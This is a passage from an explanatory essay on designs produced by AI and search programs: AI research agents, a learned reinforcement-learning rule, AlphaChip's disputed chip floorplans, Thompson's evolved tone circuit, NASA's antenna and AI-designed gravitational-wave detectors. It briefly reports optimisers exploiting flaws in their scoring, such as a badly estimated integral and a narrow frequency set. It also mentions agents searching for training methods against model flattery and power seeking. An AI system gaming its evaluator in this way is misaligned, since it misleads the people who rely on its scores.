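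All of these tasks came with a score, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks without one. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and access to the web and to processors for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

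The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers objected more to poorly chosen data and to conclusions that did not follow from it than to a lack of originality. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and the other got 2. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

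Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents proposed directions that closely matched those in the original papers, even though they had no access to them. Specialists in these questions could therefore have guessed roughly where the agents would start. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly all the same problems.

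### A learning rule whose terms nobody defined

Language models produced all the designs above, as code or descriptions that a specialist can read. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used no language model, and its result is a set of network weights.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. Many human-designed methods have the agent estimate the value V of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A standard rule for learning V is

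V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The agent moves from situation s to s′ and receives the reward r. If r plus the value of s′, discounted by γ, is more than the agent expected, it raises V(s), its value estimate for s, using step size α. In this method, called temporal-difference learning, people decided both what V means and how to update it. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether a program could discover alternatives to both.

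In the 2025 version, the agent's network produces its policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and two further lists of numbers. One list, y, describes the situation, and the other, z, describes each possible action. Nobody tells the agent what these numbers should represent. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience and sets a target for each output. The agent then adjusts its weights to reduce

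D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z),

where the hats mark the targets and D measures how far apart two outputs are.

The meta-network is the learning rule. To train it, the researchers ran a population of agents in many environments and calculated how a small change to the meta-network's weights would affect the rewards the agents earned after several updates. They then changed the weights in the direction that raised those rewards. Over time, y and z came to represent whatever helped agents learn. The agents also kept a conventional estimate of value, so the rule did not have to replace every human concept.

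*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, the version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. Disco57 scored higher than any earlier human-designed rule, though the comparison favours it somewhat because it was trained on the same games. More impressively, it also worked in three sets of environments not used in its training, including the notoriously complicated dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, trained on a wider range of environments, did better still.

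Oh and colleagues found that the predictions identified important events some way ahead, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy (roughly, how undecided the agent will be). They call this "novel semantics".

This is the section's best candidate for a design that is different in kind. An engineer trying to improve temporal-difference learning would probably not have started by making the agent predict its own indecision. But the idea has some precedent in maximum-entropy methods, which people designed. These methods reward an agent for keeping its options open, so their value estimates already include future entropy. People also chose the general scheme, in which an agent makes predictions and moves them towards targets.

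The rule is also at least partly opaque. The analysis identifies some of what its predictions track, much as probes found that AlphaZero's network represents king safety, but it doesn't explain why tracking those things helps an agent learn. Unlike the Lion optimiser, the rule has no short formula to study.

AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes one, VAD-CFR, for games in which players hide information from each other. Its mechanisms are supposedly non-intuitive, but it is a variant of regret minimisation, a human-designed method in which a player gradually favours actions that would have worked better in the past.

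### Whether human text keeps designers close to human ideas

AI designers trained on human text will probably stay closer to human ideas than self-play systems do. A language model learns which text people are likely to write, so its first proposals tend to resemble published work. AlphaGo's search was similarly biased toward moves humans would play, but it still reached Move 37 because, with enough trials, an evaluator can steer a search away from its starting point.

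The best evidence of such a bias comes from the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues collected. For each bad behaviour, the agents converged on one type of training, usually the one that dominated the literature on that behaviour. On flattery, 98% of the methods followed the same approach from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When five agents started from five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

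The agents may have had good reason to converge. In two cases, they switched to another type of training once it performed better. Access to the literature also seemed to help. A run on flattery closed 29.4% of the gap with a prepared survey of earlier papers, compared with 20.7% without one. Chen and colleagues caution that repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than the difference between these two results.

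Human researchers stay close to published ideas too. Language models with web search rated how surprising each method was on a scale from 1 to 100. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas scored 36 and 41. By this measure, the agents were about as original as specialists, but the judges were trained on human text and might miss novelty that a person would notice.

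The number of trials may matter as much as the training text. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, while ASI-ARCH trained 1,773 networks and Chen and colleagues' agents tested a few hundred methods at most for each behaviour in the main study. A search with so few trials cannot move far from its starting point. The rules of these projects also favoured familiar ideas. Chen and colleagues' agents had to cite at least five papers for every method, and ASI-ARCH's judge used two human designs as reference points when scoring.

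Whether a system learned from human text only loosely predicts whether its ideas resemble human ones. AutoML-Zero had no human text and still rediscovered gradient descent, whereas a model trained on enormous amounts of human text wrote the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including the code that Moshkovitz found so alien. None of these projects isolated the effect of human text by comparing two searches with the same evaluator and number of trials, only one of which had learned from human papers.

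Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could move further from the literature if they had to. They repeated two of the searches but allowed only methods that a language model rated above 60 for surprise. The winning methods' surprise ratings rose to 64 in the flattery search and 66 in the power-seeking search, and their scores on the original tests were as good as before or better. In the separate behavioural audit, the more surprising method was much safer on power seeking, but on flattery it was worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than no training.

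## Whether unusual chip floorplans were better ones

A strange design is evidence of insight only if it is also better than ordinary ones, as the mixed results of Chen and colleagues' more surprising methods suggest. Chip floorplans are a good test because engineers can measure their quality, for instance by wire length and power use. In 2021, Google researchers reported that a program could match or beat the company's own engineers with layouts that looked different from theirs.

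### What makes a good floorplan

A chip is divided into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. A block can hold a few hundred macros (large components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). The hard part of floorplanning is deciding where the macros go. Software then fits the cells around them and routes the wires.

Engineers usually push macros towards the edges of the block so that the cells have one unbroken area in the middle, and they keep macros that exchange data close together. They then run the layout through commercial design software, which can take up to 72 hours to evaluate it, and revise it. According to Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, engineers repeat this for months. They look at several measures:

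- Wire length matters because long wires use more power and slow signals down.
- Congestion is high where too many wires have to pass through the same area. Above about 1%, a layout is unlikely to work.
- Timing measures how late signals arrive. The worst violation is the delay of the latest signal, and the total violation adds up the delays of all the late ones.
- Power and the area of the logic cells should both be low.

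These goals conflict. Packing components tightly shortens the wires, for example, but leaves less room for them.

Before any wires exist, designers estimate the length of each connection as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points it joins:

(max x − min x) + (max y − min y).

For a connection joining points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the width plus height of the smallest box around them is 3 + 5 = 8. The sum of these values over all connections is quick to compute and predicts the final wire length reasonably well.

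### How AlphaChip places macros

Google named its program AlphaChip in 2024. It treats floorplanning as a single-player game:

1. A neural network reads the list of components, their connections and the layout so far.
2. It takes the next macro, starting with the largest, and gives a probability to every square of a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns. The program rules out squares that would become too crowded.
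3. After the last macro, a simple physical model places the logic cells in clusters. Imaginary springs pull connected components together, and a repulsive force separates those that overlap.
4. The program receives a reward, R = −W − λC − γD, where W, C and D are estimates of wire length, congestion and density, and λ and γ are weights. Every earlier step earns nothing.
5. Training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

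The commercial software would evaluate floorplans more accurately, but the network needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, so the reward has to take milliseconds to compute. This fast estimate leaves out timing and power, so Mirhoseini and colleagues used wire length as a proxy for both.

The network first trains on other blocks for 48 hours, which is called pre-training. It then spends up to six hours on the block it has to lay out.

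### How the layouts looked and what Google claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues show pictures of a human layout and an AlphaChip layout for the same block of a TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaChip placed the macros in a "donut-shaped" ring around the logic cells. Its layout used 55.42 metres of wire, 2.9% less than the human layout's 57.07. Google blurred both pictures to protect its designs, so outsiders can compare only the rough shapes.

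Arranging macros in a ring is fairly familiar to engineers, who also push them outwards. Mirhoseini and colleagues explain that leaving room for the logic cells raises the reward. A pre-trained network left this room in its first attempt at a new chip, while one trained from scratch took many hours to learn this.

The main comparison covered five TPU blocks that AlphaChip had not trained on. AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst timing violation than the TPU team's best layouts in all five blocks, a smaller cell area in four, and lower power and shorter wire length in three each. But the total timing violation was higher in three blocks, and horizontal congestion was higher in four but still well below 1%. These results fit the abstract's claim that the layouts were "superior or comparable" to human ones.

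Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other. RePlAce's layouts used less wire than AlphaChip's in three of the five blocks, but they judged three of RePlAce's layouts unusable because of timing or congestion.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a blind test from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layouts came first most often, followed by human ones. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The paper doesn't give AlphaChip's score against the human engineers.

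The TPU team did not trust AlphaChip's layouts at first. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to persuade the team to use them, even after AlphaChip outperformed human experts on the measurements.

### Simulated annealing and "Stronger Baselines"

Simulated annealing is a much older method, named after the slow cooling of hot metal. It starts from any layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and keeps a harmful one with probability

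exp[(old cost − new cost) / t].

The "temperature" t falls during the run. If a change raises the cost by 0.01, the chance of keeping it is about 37% when t is 0.01 but only about 0.005% when t is 0.001. Early on, the program can therefore escape from a mediocre layout by first making it worse.

In the 2021 tests, annealing produced layouts with 14.4% higher estimated wire length and 24.1% higher estimated congestion than AlphaChip's. Mirhoseini and colleagues gave annealing 2,880 processor-hours and AlphaChip 1,920, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Pre-training AlphaChip took another 19,200 hours by the same count, although one pre-trained network can serve many blocks.

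Other researchers at Google thought this annealing program was too weak. In an internal paper, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, Bae, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues gave annealing more kinds of moves and better starting layouts. They tested it on 17 public circuits from IBM and 20 TPU blocks, and claimed it outperformed Google's learned method. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) reproduces one of their examples, in which the learned method used 44.1 units of wire on an IBM circuit and RePlAce used 27.5.

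Google declined to publish the paper. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found its conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say that short scripts produced much better results for the learned method than the paper had reported. Outsiders cannot repeat the TPU comparison, so they cannot tell which Google team ran it properly.

### The first outside test and the objections to it

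The manuscript became public in March 2022, according to slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, chip-design researchers at the University of California, San Diego. They then ran their own test, reported in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Google had released only part of its code and none of the TPU data, so the researchers rebuilt the missing parts and used public designs. Annealing and a commercial program both outperformed Google's code.

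Goldie and colleagues replied that this was not a test of their method. They had four main objections:

- The researchers had not pre-trained the network. On a public processor design called Ariane, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six.
- They used 26 processes to collect experience, where Google had used 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
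- They stopped training too early on four of the six designs.
- They used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks were below 7 nanometres and had different routing problems.

Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, sided with the critics. In *The False Dawn* (2023), he combined the two sets of tests and concluded that Google's method was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software, and slower too. He also noted that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open contest in 2023. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, his later version of this critique, points out that AlphaChip places each macro once and cannot move it afterward, whereas annealing can keep adjusting all of them.

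Both sides had interests at stake. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov did not disclose co-writing "Stronger Baselines" or working for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. They were themselves defending their invention with data from their own company. Markov also alleged scientific misconduct, which they deny.

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the original paper saying that critics had questioned its performance claims. An article that had introduced the paper in the same issue of *Nature* was retracted by its author. *Nature* investigated and arranged a second peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's conclusion from April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* removed its note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, and Google released a pre-trained network.

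The addendum did not satisfy Markov. It gave results for one more secret TPU block, and he worried that the released network might have been trained on the same circuits that people would use to test it. If so, later tests would overstate AlphaChip's performance.

### The test with Google's pre-trained network

The release let outsiders answer the objection about pre-training. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, updated 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues started from Google's network and trained it further on each test design. They used 256 collecting processes, trained for twice the recommended length, and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. A journal accepted the study in December 2025 after peer review.

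They also improved the annealing program. It runs 80 searches in parallel and stops nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. The results below are for MemPool Group, a large public design, in an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Estimated cost | Final wire length | Power | Total timing violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
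| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.063 | 27.2 m | 1,402 mW | 629 ns | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 m | 1,402 mW | 941 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 m | 1,387 mW | 820 ns | 36 minutes |
| Commercial program (Cadence) | 1.541 | 23.3 m | 1,343 mW | 225 ns | 65 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.614 | 24.6 m | 1,354 mW | 193 ns | under 12 hours |

AlphaChip's layout has the best estimated score, which is what it trains on, and the human expert's has the worst. But in the finished design, the human layout has 10% less wire than AlphaChip's and less than a third of its total timing violation. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $3,700 and the annealing run about $33.

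Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine combinations of design and technology and a better estimated cost in six, but AlphaChip had the lower total timing violation in more than half. Human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on larger designs. The results were closer on the smaller Ariane design, and AlphaChip used 14% less wire than the expert in the 7-nanometre version.

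Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. For BlackParrot, a four-core processor, the pre-trained network produced a layout in 7-nanometre technology with 8.9 metres of wire, 22% less than a network trained from scratch. But annealing produced one with only 7.3 metres, and the human expert's had 6.5. On Ariane, pre-training did not save much time.

The objection about computing power now looks weak. Both sides cite the same follow-up study by Google researchers, which found that eight graphics processors gave better results than fewer but did not test more than eight. Cheng and colleagues also ran AlphaChip on the one 7-nanometre design that Google had made public, a version of Ariane. They reached an estimated cost of 0.761, better than Google's published result of 0.787, so they were probably running it correctly. Annealing reached 0.750, and its estimated wire length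 was 14% shorter than AlphaChip's.

Goldie and colleagues had also called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software that came out years later, so Cheng and colleagues tried a 2019 version of the Cadence program on Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's but had a somewhat higher total timing violation.

These tests largely settle what AlphaChip can do on public designs, but not whether it beat Google's engineers on the TPU blocks in the original paper, because nobody outside the company has those blocks, the practice data or the exact software settings. Another team at Google replicated the results, but as of November 2025 Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction outside the company. Several people outside Cheng's group have replicated its annealing results. Google and DeepMind did not provide any AlphaChip results on standard benchmarks when the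 magazine Communications of the ACM asked for them.

### Use in Google's chips

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) calls the layouts in its chips "superhuman". Goldie and colleagues list how many went into each design that Google sent for manufacture:

| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
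| Trillium (the sixth TPU generation) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion, a general-purpose processor | March 2024 | 7 |

They add that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

These figures are good evidence that the layouts work. As Goldie and colleagues point out, Google has a lot of money at stake in its TPUs and little reason to accept poor layouts just to support a research paper. But a layout can be good enough to manufacture without being the best available. To show that AlphaChip's were the best, Google would have to publish a comparison with strong annealing and current commercial software on the same blocks.

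Google's engineers also finished AlphaChip's first production layouts with simulated annealing, which shortened the wires by another 1.07% on average, mainly by correcting the orientation of macros. They later replaced this step with a faster one.

### Where the odd shapes came from

Critics suspected that AlphaChip succeeded partly because of the rough layout that commercial software produces before it begins. Google's method used the positions in that layout to group logic cells into clusters. In their 2023 test, Cheng and colleagues found that this information shortened the final wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed it on a TPU block and saw no harm, with an estimated wire length of 5,176 units with the information and 5,133 without.

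The updated study supports Google on this point. Cheng and colleagues tested Ariane with the rough layout, with no starting positions, and with every component piled in the centre or in one of two corners. The final wire length ranged from 0.95 to 1.03 metres and was longest with the rough layout. The starting positions are therefore unlikely to explain either AlphaChip's performance or the shape of its layouts.

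The scoring rule better explains the unusual layouts. In the MemPool Group test, the score's crowding penalty was 1.758 for the human layout, 1.170 for AlphaChip's and 1.305 for annealing's. AlphaChip trained on this score and annealing searched on it, and both spread the components out more than the human expert did. The same gap appears in the other designs. Annealing has no neural network and no experience of earlier chips, so neither is necessary to produce such a layout.

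The grid probably also contributed. Markov argues that a coarse grid forces small macros apart and breaks up the open areas that logic cells need. He blames the grid for the extra wire on the IBM circuit, where RePlAce could put macros anywhere. As for the ring, half the annealing searches in the updated study begin with macros in a spiral around the edge of the block. People wrote that starting rule, which came from "Stronger Baselines".

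None of these studies measured how closely the finished shapes resemble each other. AlphaChip may still have learned something useful about TPU blocks in particular, but the score it learned from predicts the quality of the finished chip poorly. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 of AlphaChip's better layouts for Ariane by this score and again by the final measurements. Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total timing violation. Goldie and colleagues consider weak correlations normal in machine learning, and selecting only good layouts does tend to lower them. Even so, a program that keeps improving this score will often change the layout without improving the timing.

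*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes replacing the score with a reward learned from human experts' layouts, because wire length is only one of many things that make a placement good. Programs trained this way should produce layouts that look more like human ones.

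## Circuits and instruments that work but resist explanation

Researchers could trace much of the odd look of AlphaChip's floorplans to the score it learned from. A few other machine-designed devices have been much harder to account for. The best known is a circuit from the mid-1990s that can tell two tones apart, although even the researcher behind it could not fully explain how.

### Thompson's tone detector

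In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit depends on the settings in its memory. The chip has 4,096 cells in a square grid, each a small logic unit wired to its four neighbours. Thompson used only a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, whose settings take up 1,800 bits.

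The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once every millisecond, and many people thought that 100 such cells could not do the job alone.

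The search was a conventional evolutionary one, except that it tested every candidate on the real chip:

1. The program started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage over each burst.
3. It gave the circuit the score |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz totals) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz totals)| / 10. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal, and Thompson chose them so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero.
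4. It carried the best string over unchanged and made 49 new ones by combining and mutating strings from all 50, with better strings more likely to become parents.

After 220 generations, the best circuit was still basically copying its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks.

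Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these severely damaged performance, even though no other cell used its logic output. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and on the particular piece of silicon it ran on. It worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he loaded the same design into another region of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations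 of evolution restored perfect performance. In later tests, the original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson believed a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but conceded that a "genius" might prove him wrong. He did not compare the circuit with a human design for the same 100 cells.

### What later analysis explained

Science Frontiers (1998), a popular account, reported that Thompson admitted he had no idea how the device worked. *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a more determined investigation, later explained most of its behavior.

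The circuit turned out to measure the length of single pulses, the periods when the input is high, which last 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The output settles on the right value within 0.2 microseconds of the end of a pulse. But almost the whole circuit goes still within 0.02 microseconds of the start of the pulse, and the researchers could find no activity anywhere in it until the pulse was over, so it is unclear how the circuit keeps track of the time.

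The researchers looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse, and the internal signals they routed to the chip's pins were flat. They built a detector on the chip to catch very short pulses circulating in the loops, but it detected none. They also simulated the circuit with many different delays and rebuilt it from separate small chips, but neither version could do the task.

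They had more success explaining what happens after the pulse. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the first tenth of a microsecond of this oscillation depends on how long the pulse was. Two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. A simulation of this stage worked, and it also explained the effect of the unwired cells. These cells all lie on or next to the paths that carry signals out of the oscillating part, so interfering with them seems to alter the signals' delays. Changing those delays in the simulation had a similar effect.

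The remaining mystery is how a long pulse makes the oscillating part start differently. The researchers ruled out self-heating, among other causes, and guessed that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. If they were right, the search had found an accidental substitute for the capacitor that Thompson withheld. The timing principle would then be old, although digital designers normally try to keep such effects out of their circuits.

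Thompson's circuit is therefore only partly opaque, and whether it is different in kind depends partly on the answer to that last question. It is still one of the best candidates for an alien design. The partial explanation also showed that the circuit is very unlikely to fail suddenly after running for a long time, because every pulse returns it to a known state. Tests lasting a few seconds could not have shown this.

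### NASA's bent-wire antenna

A similar search produced an antenna that looks just as strange but is much less mysterious. It flew on the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched on 22 March 2006, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

People chose to make the antenna from plain wire. They first specified four identical arms, then a single unbranched one after NASA moved the satellites to a lower orbit and changed the requirements. The program represented each candidate as a list of instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". An electromagnetic simulator calculated how the resulting antenna would perform. The final score was the product of three penalties, for a poor electrical match with the radio, weak signals in the required directions, and signals that varied as the satellite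 turned. SpaceNews quotes Jason Lohn of NASA as saying that the team told the program what performance it wanted and the program did the rest.

The evolved antenna was a small wire with several bends in seemingly arbitrary directions. Linden and colleagues thought an expert would have been unlikely to produce it. NASA had also hired a contractor, who designed a conventional antenna of four wires wound into a helix. Each satellite needed two antennas. On a mock-up, efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each, and 93% with two evolved ones. The plot of these measurements is labelled with a different design number from the antenna that flew, so the figures may be for a closely related design. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the conventional one about five.

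An engineer might struggle to say what any particular bend in the wire is for. But the simulator could use well-known equations to predict how the whole wire would radiate, and tests in a radio-proof chamber confirmed that the antenna met NASA's requirements. Linden and colleagues don't suggest that the physics puzzled them.

### Wireless chips from Princeton

In high-frequency wireless chips, the shapes of the metal structures that carry and radiate signals are a large part of the design. Engineers usually choose a template for these structures and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. Deep-learning models make the search fast enough to finish in minutes.

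In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta divide a surface into small pieces, so the antenna can take almost any shape. They say they are looking for "non-intuitive designs" that might outperform those based on templates. This is a weaker claim than saying the designs resist explanation, since an unintuitive shape can still behave exactly as standard equations predict.

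The drawback of this speed is that accurate predictors can be hard to train for such large design spaces, according to *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, a conference paper on the same approach. A search that relies on an inaccurate predictor may choose a shape because of the predictor's error, much as AlphaEvolve exploited a badly estimated integral. People therefore need to check the chosen shapes with a full simulation or a measurement.

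### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves from colliding black holes stretch and squeeze space. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and comparing the returning beams. The waves change the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton.

Physicists had often used computers to tune the parts of gravitational wave detectors, but people had always designed the layout. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, let a program called Urania search for the layout too. They began with a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all light through is effectively absent, so Urania could add or remove parts by gradually changing their transparency. A five-by-five grid had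 up to 463 adjustable settings, including laser power and the distances between parts.

Urania ran about 1,000 local searches in parallel, starting mostly from the better designs found so far, while other processes removed parts that made no difference. The score measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies and penalized dangerously strong light. When the researchers used fewer frequencies, the program found useless designs that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours.

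As a strong baseline, the researchers took LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, and optimised more than 50 of its settings separately for each frequency range. They say that 50 designs beat it, but their breakdown adds up to 59: seven for general use, ten for low frequencies, three for supernovae and 39 for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. The best design in the last group is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the baseline, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large.

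All these figures come from simulations, and none of the detectors has been built. The main comparisons also leave out thermal noise, the jitter caused by heat in the mirrors. Krenn and colleagues found that this noise was unacceptably high in simplified designs with very short light paths, so they had to optimise those designs again with paths of at least five metres. The general-purpose design would need better mirror coatings to show its full advantage.

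### Older ideas inside the new detectors

In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who had helped optimise LIGO, says the AI's first outputs "looked like alien things or AI things". He says he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team simplified the designs and spent months working out what one of them did.

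That design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before it reaches the detector. According to Quanta Magazine, the team realised that the design was probably reducing quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The paper by Krenn and colleagues gives a similar explanation for the general-purpose design. Random variations in the light's intensity move the mirrors and disturb the measurement. A three-kilometre filter lets the detector read the light in a way that largely cancels this disturbance. A 2002 paper had proposed such a scheme, called variational readout. Urania's version also leaks a little light back into the arms, which improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

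Most of the designs the team studied are also unusual in feeding each arm from its own laser, rather than splitting one beam between the two. Krenn and colleagues point out that this resembles a layout Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, proposed by 1983.

The supernova design depends on mirrors that weigh only ten grams. The light pushes them so strongly that the gravitational-wave signal grows about a thousandfold, while the noise grows much less. Physicists already knew this effect, called the optical spring, and Krenn and colleagues call the design a new generalisation of it. They found the neutron-star design the least intuitive of the three they explain in detail. To make it simple enough to present, they accepted a version half as sensitive as the original.

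Adhikari's group claims on its website, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, that the best designs contain "entirely new physics ideas". The paper's explanations support a more modest description of the two designs with clear precedents, which extend known ideas in unexpected combinations. These two look like refinements that took a few months to understand. The other designs, which Krenn and colleagues have published in an online collection, are harder to classify. Hanks, who covered the work for The Debrief, notes that many of the program's tricks remain baffling.

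### Conditions that favour opaque designs

All these searches could change low-level details of a design, such as a few bits in a chip's settings, one bend in a wire or the transparency of a single mirror. They scored designs mainly on performance, within limits such as size or laser power, with no added points for a structure that people could understand.

Thompson explains that human engineers have to divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts affect each other, and then treat each group of parts as a single unit. His own search had no such rule, and the circuit it found has no neat modules. In a design like that, there may be no simple way to describe what one component does. Klimesch writes in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that automated design has "biases distinct from those of human experts".

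The NASA antenna met these conditions too, but its design isn't opaque. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Lohn observes that several algorithms had arrived at designs that inventors had already patented.

Where designs were tested also seems to matter. The antenna and detector searches scored candidates in simulators, so the winning designs could use only physical effects that people had programmed in. Thompson scored his on a real chip, where a circuit could use any physical effect in the silicon. His circuit worked on the chip but failed in simulation, which is good evidence that it relied on something the simulation left out. This pattern is plausible, but with so few cases it remains untested.

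None of these search programs was generally intelligent. Thompson's ran on an ordinary desktop computer and did little more than copy, combine and alter strings of bits. Urania's local searches used an adapted version of a standard numerical method from 1970. Evidently, a program can design a device that people can't explain even if it understands the device no better than they do.

### Whether more effort would explain them

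These designs may have stayed opaque only because too few people tried to explain them. That explanation fits the detectors well. The one Adhikari called ridiculous made sense after a few months of work. The paper analyses only three of at least 50 in detail, so the rest may be unexplained mostly because nobody has studied them as closely.

The way a program presents its designs also affects how hard they are to understand. Before Urania, Krenn wrote MELVIN, a program that designed quantum optics experiments. According to Scientific American, he and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand its results, but could understand those of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. A later program from his group proposed a new way to entangle particles that had never met. According to Quanta Magazine, Krenn was at first convinced that the design must be wrong. His team found that it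 used ideas from another area of optics. In December 2024, physicists in China built the experiment and confirmed that it worked.

Lack of effort is a less plausible reason that the evolved circuits remain unexplained. In a 2002 paper, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described evolving oscillators, circuits that produce a repeating signal. Salon reports that many of these were hard to analyse later, including some that used no unexpected loopholes. The investigators of Thompson's circuit tried simulation, reconstruction, power measurements and a study of its evolutionary ancestors, but could not identify the timing mechanism. Their work was harder because connecting a wire to an internal signal sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working.

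## What the cases imply about designers smarter than people

Thompson's tone detector came from a very simple program, yet the people who investigated it could not say how it kept time. Far more capable programs may design future AI systems, and some writers expect the results to be beyond people altogether. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes superintelligence as operating "beyond human intuition" and compares people to ants, which cannot understand why anyone builds a city. One way to set out the argument is this:

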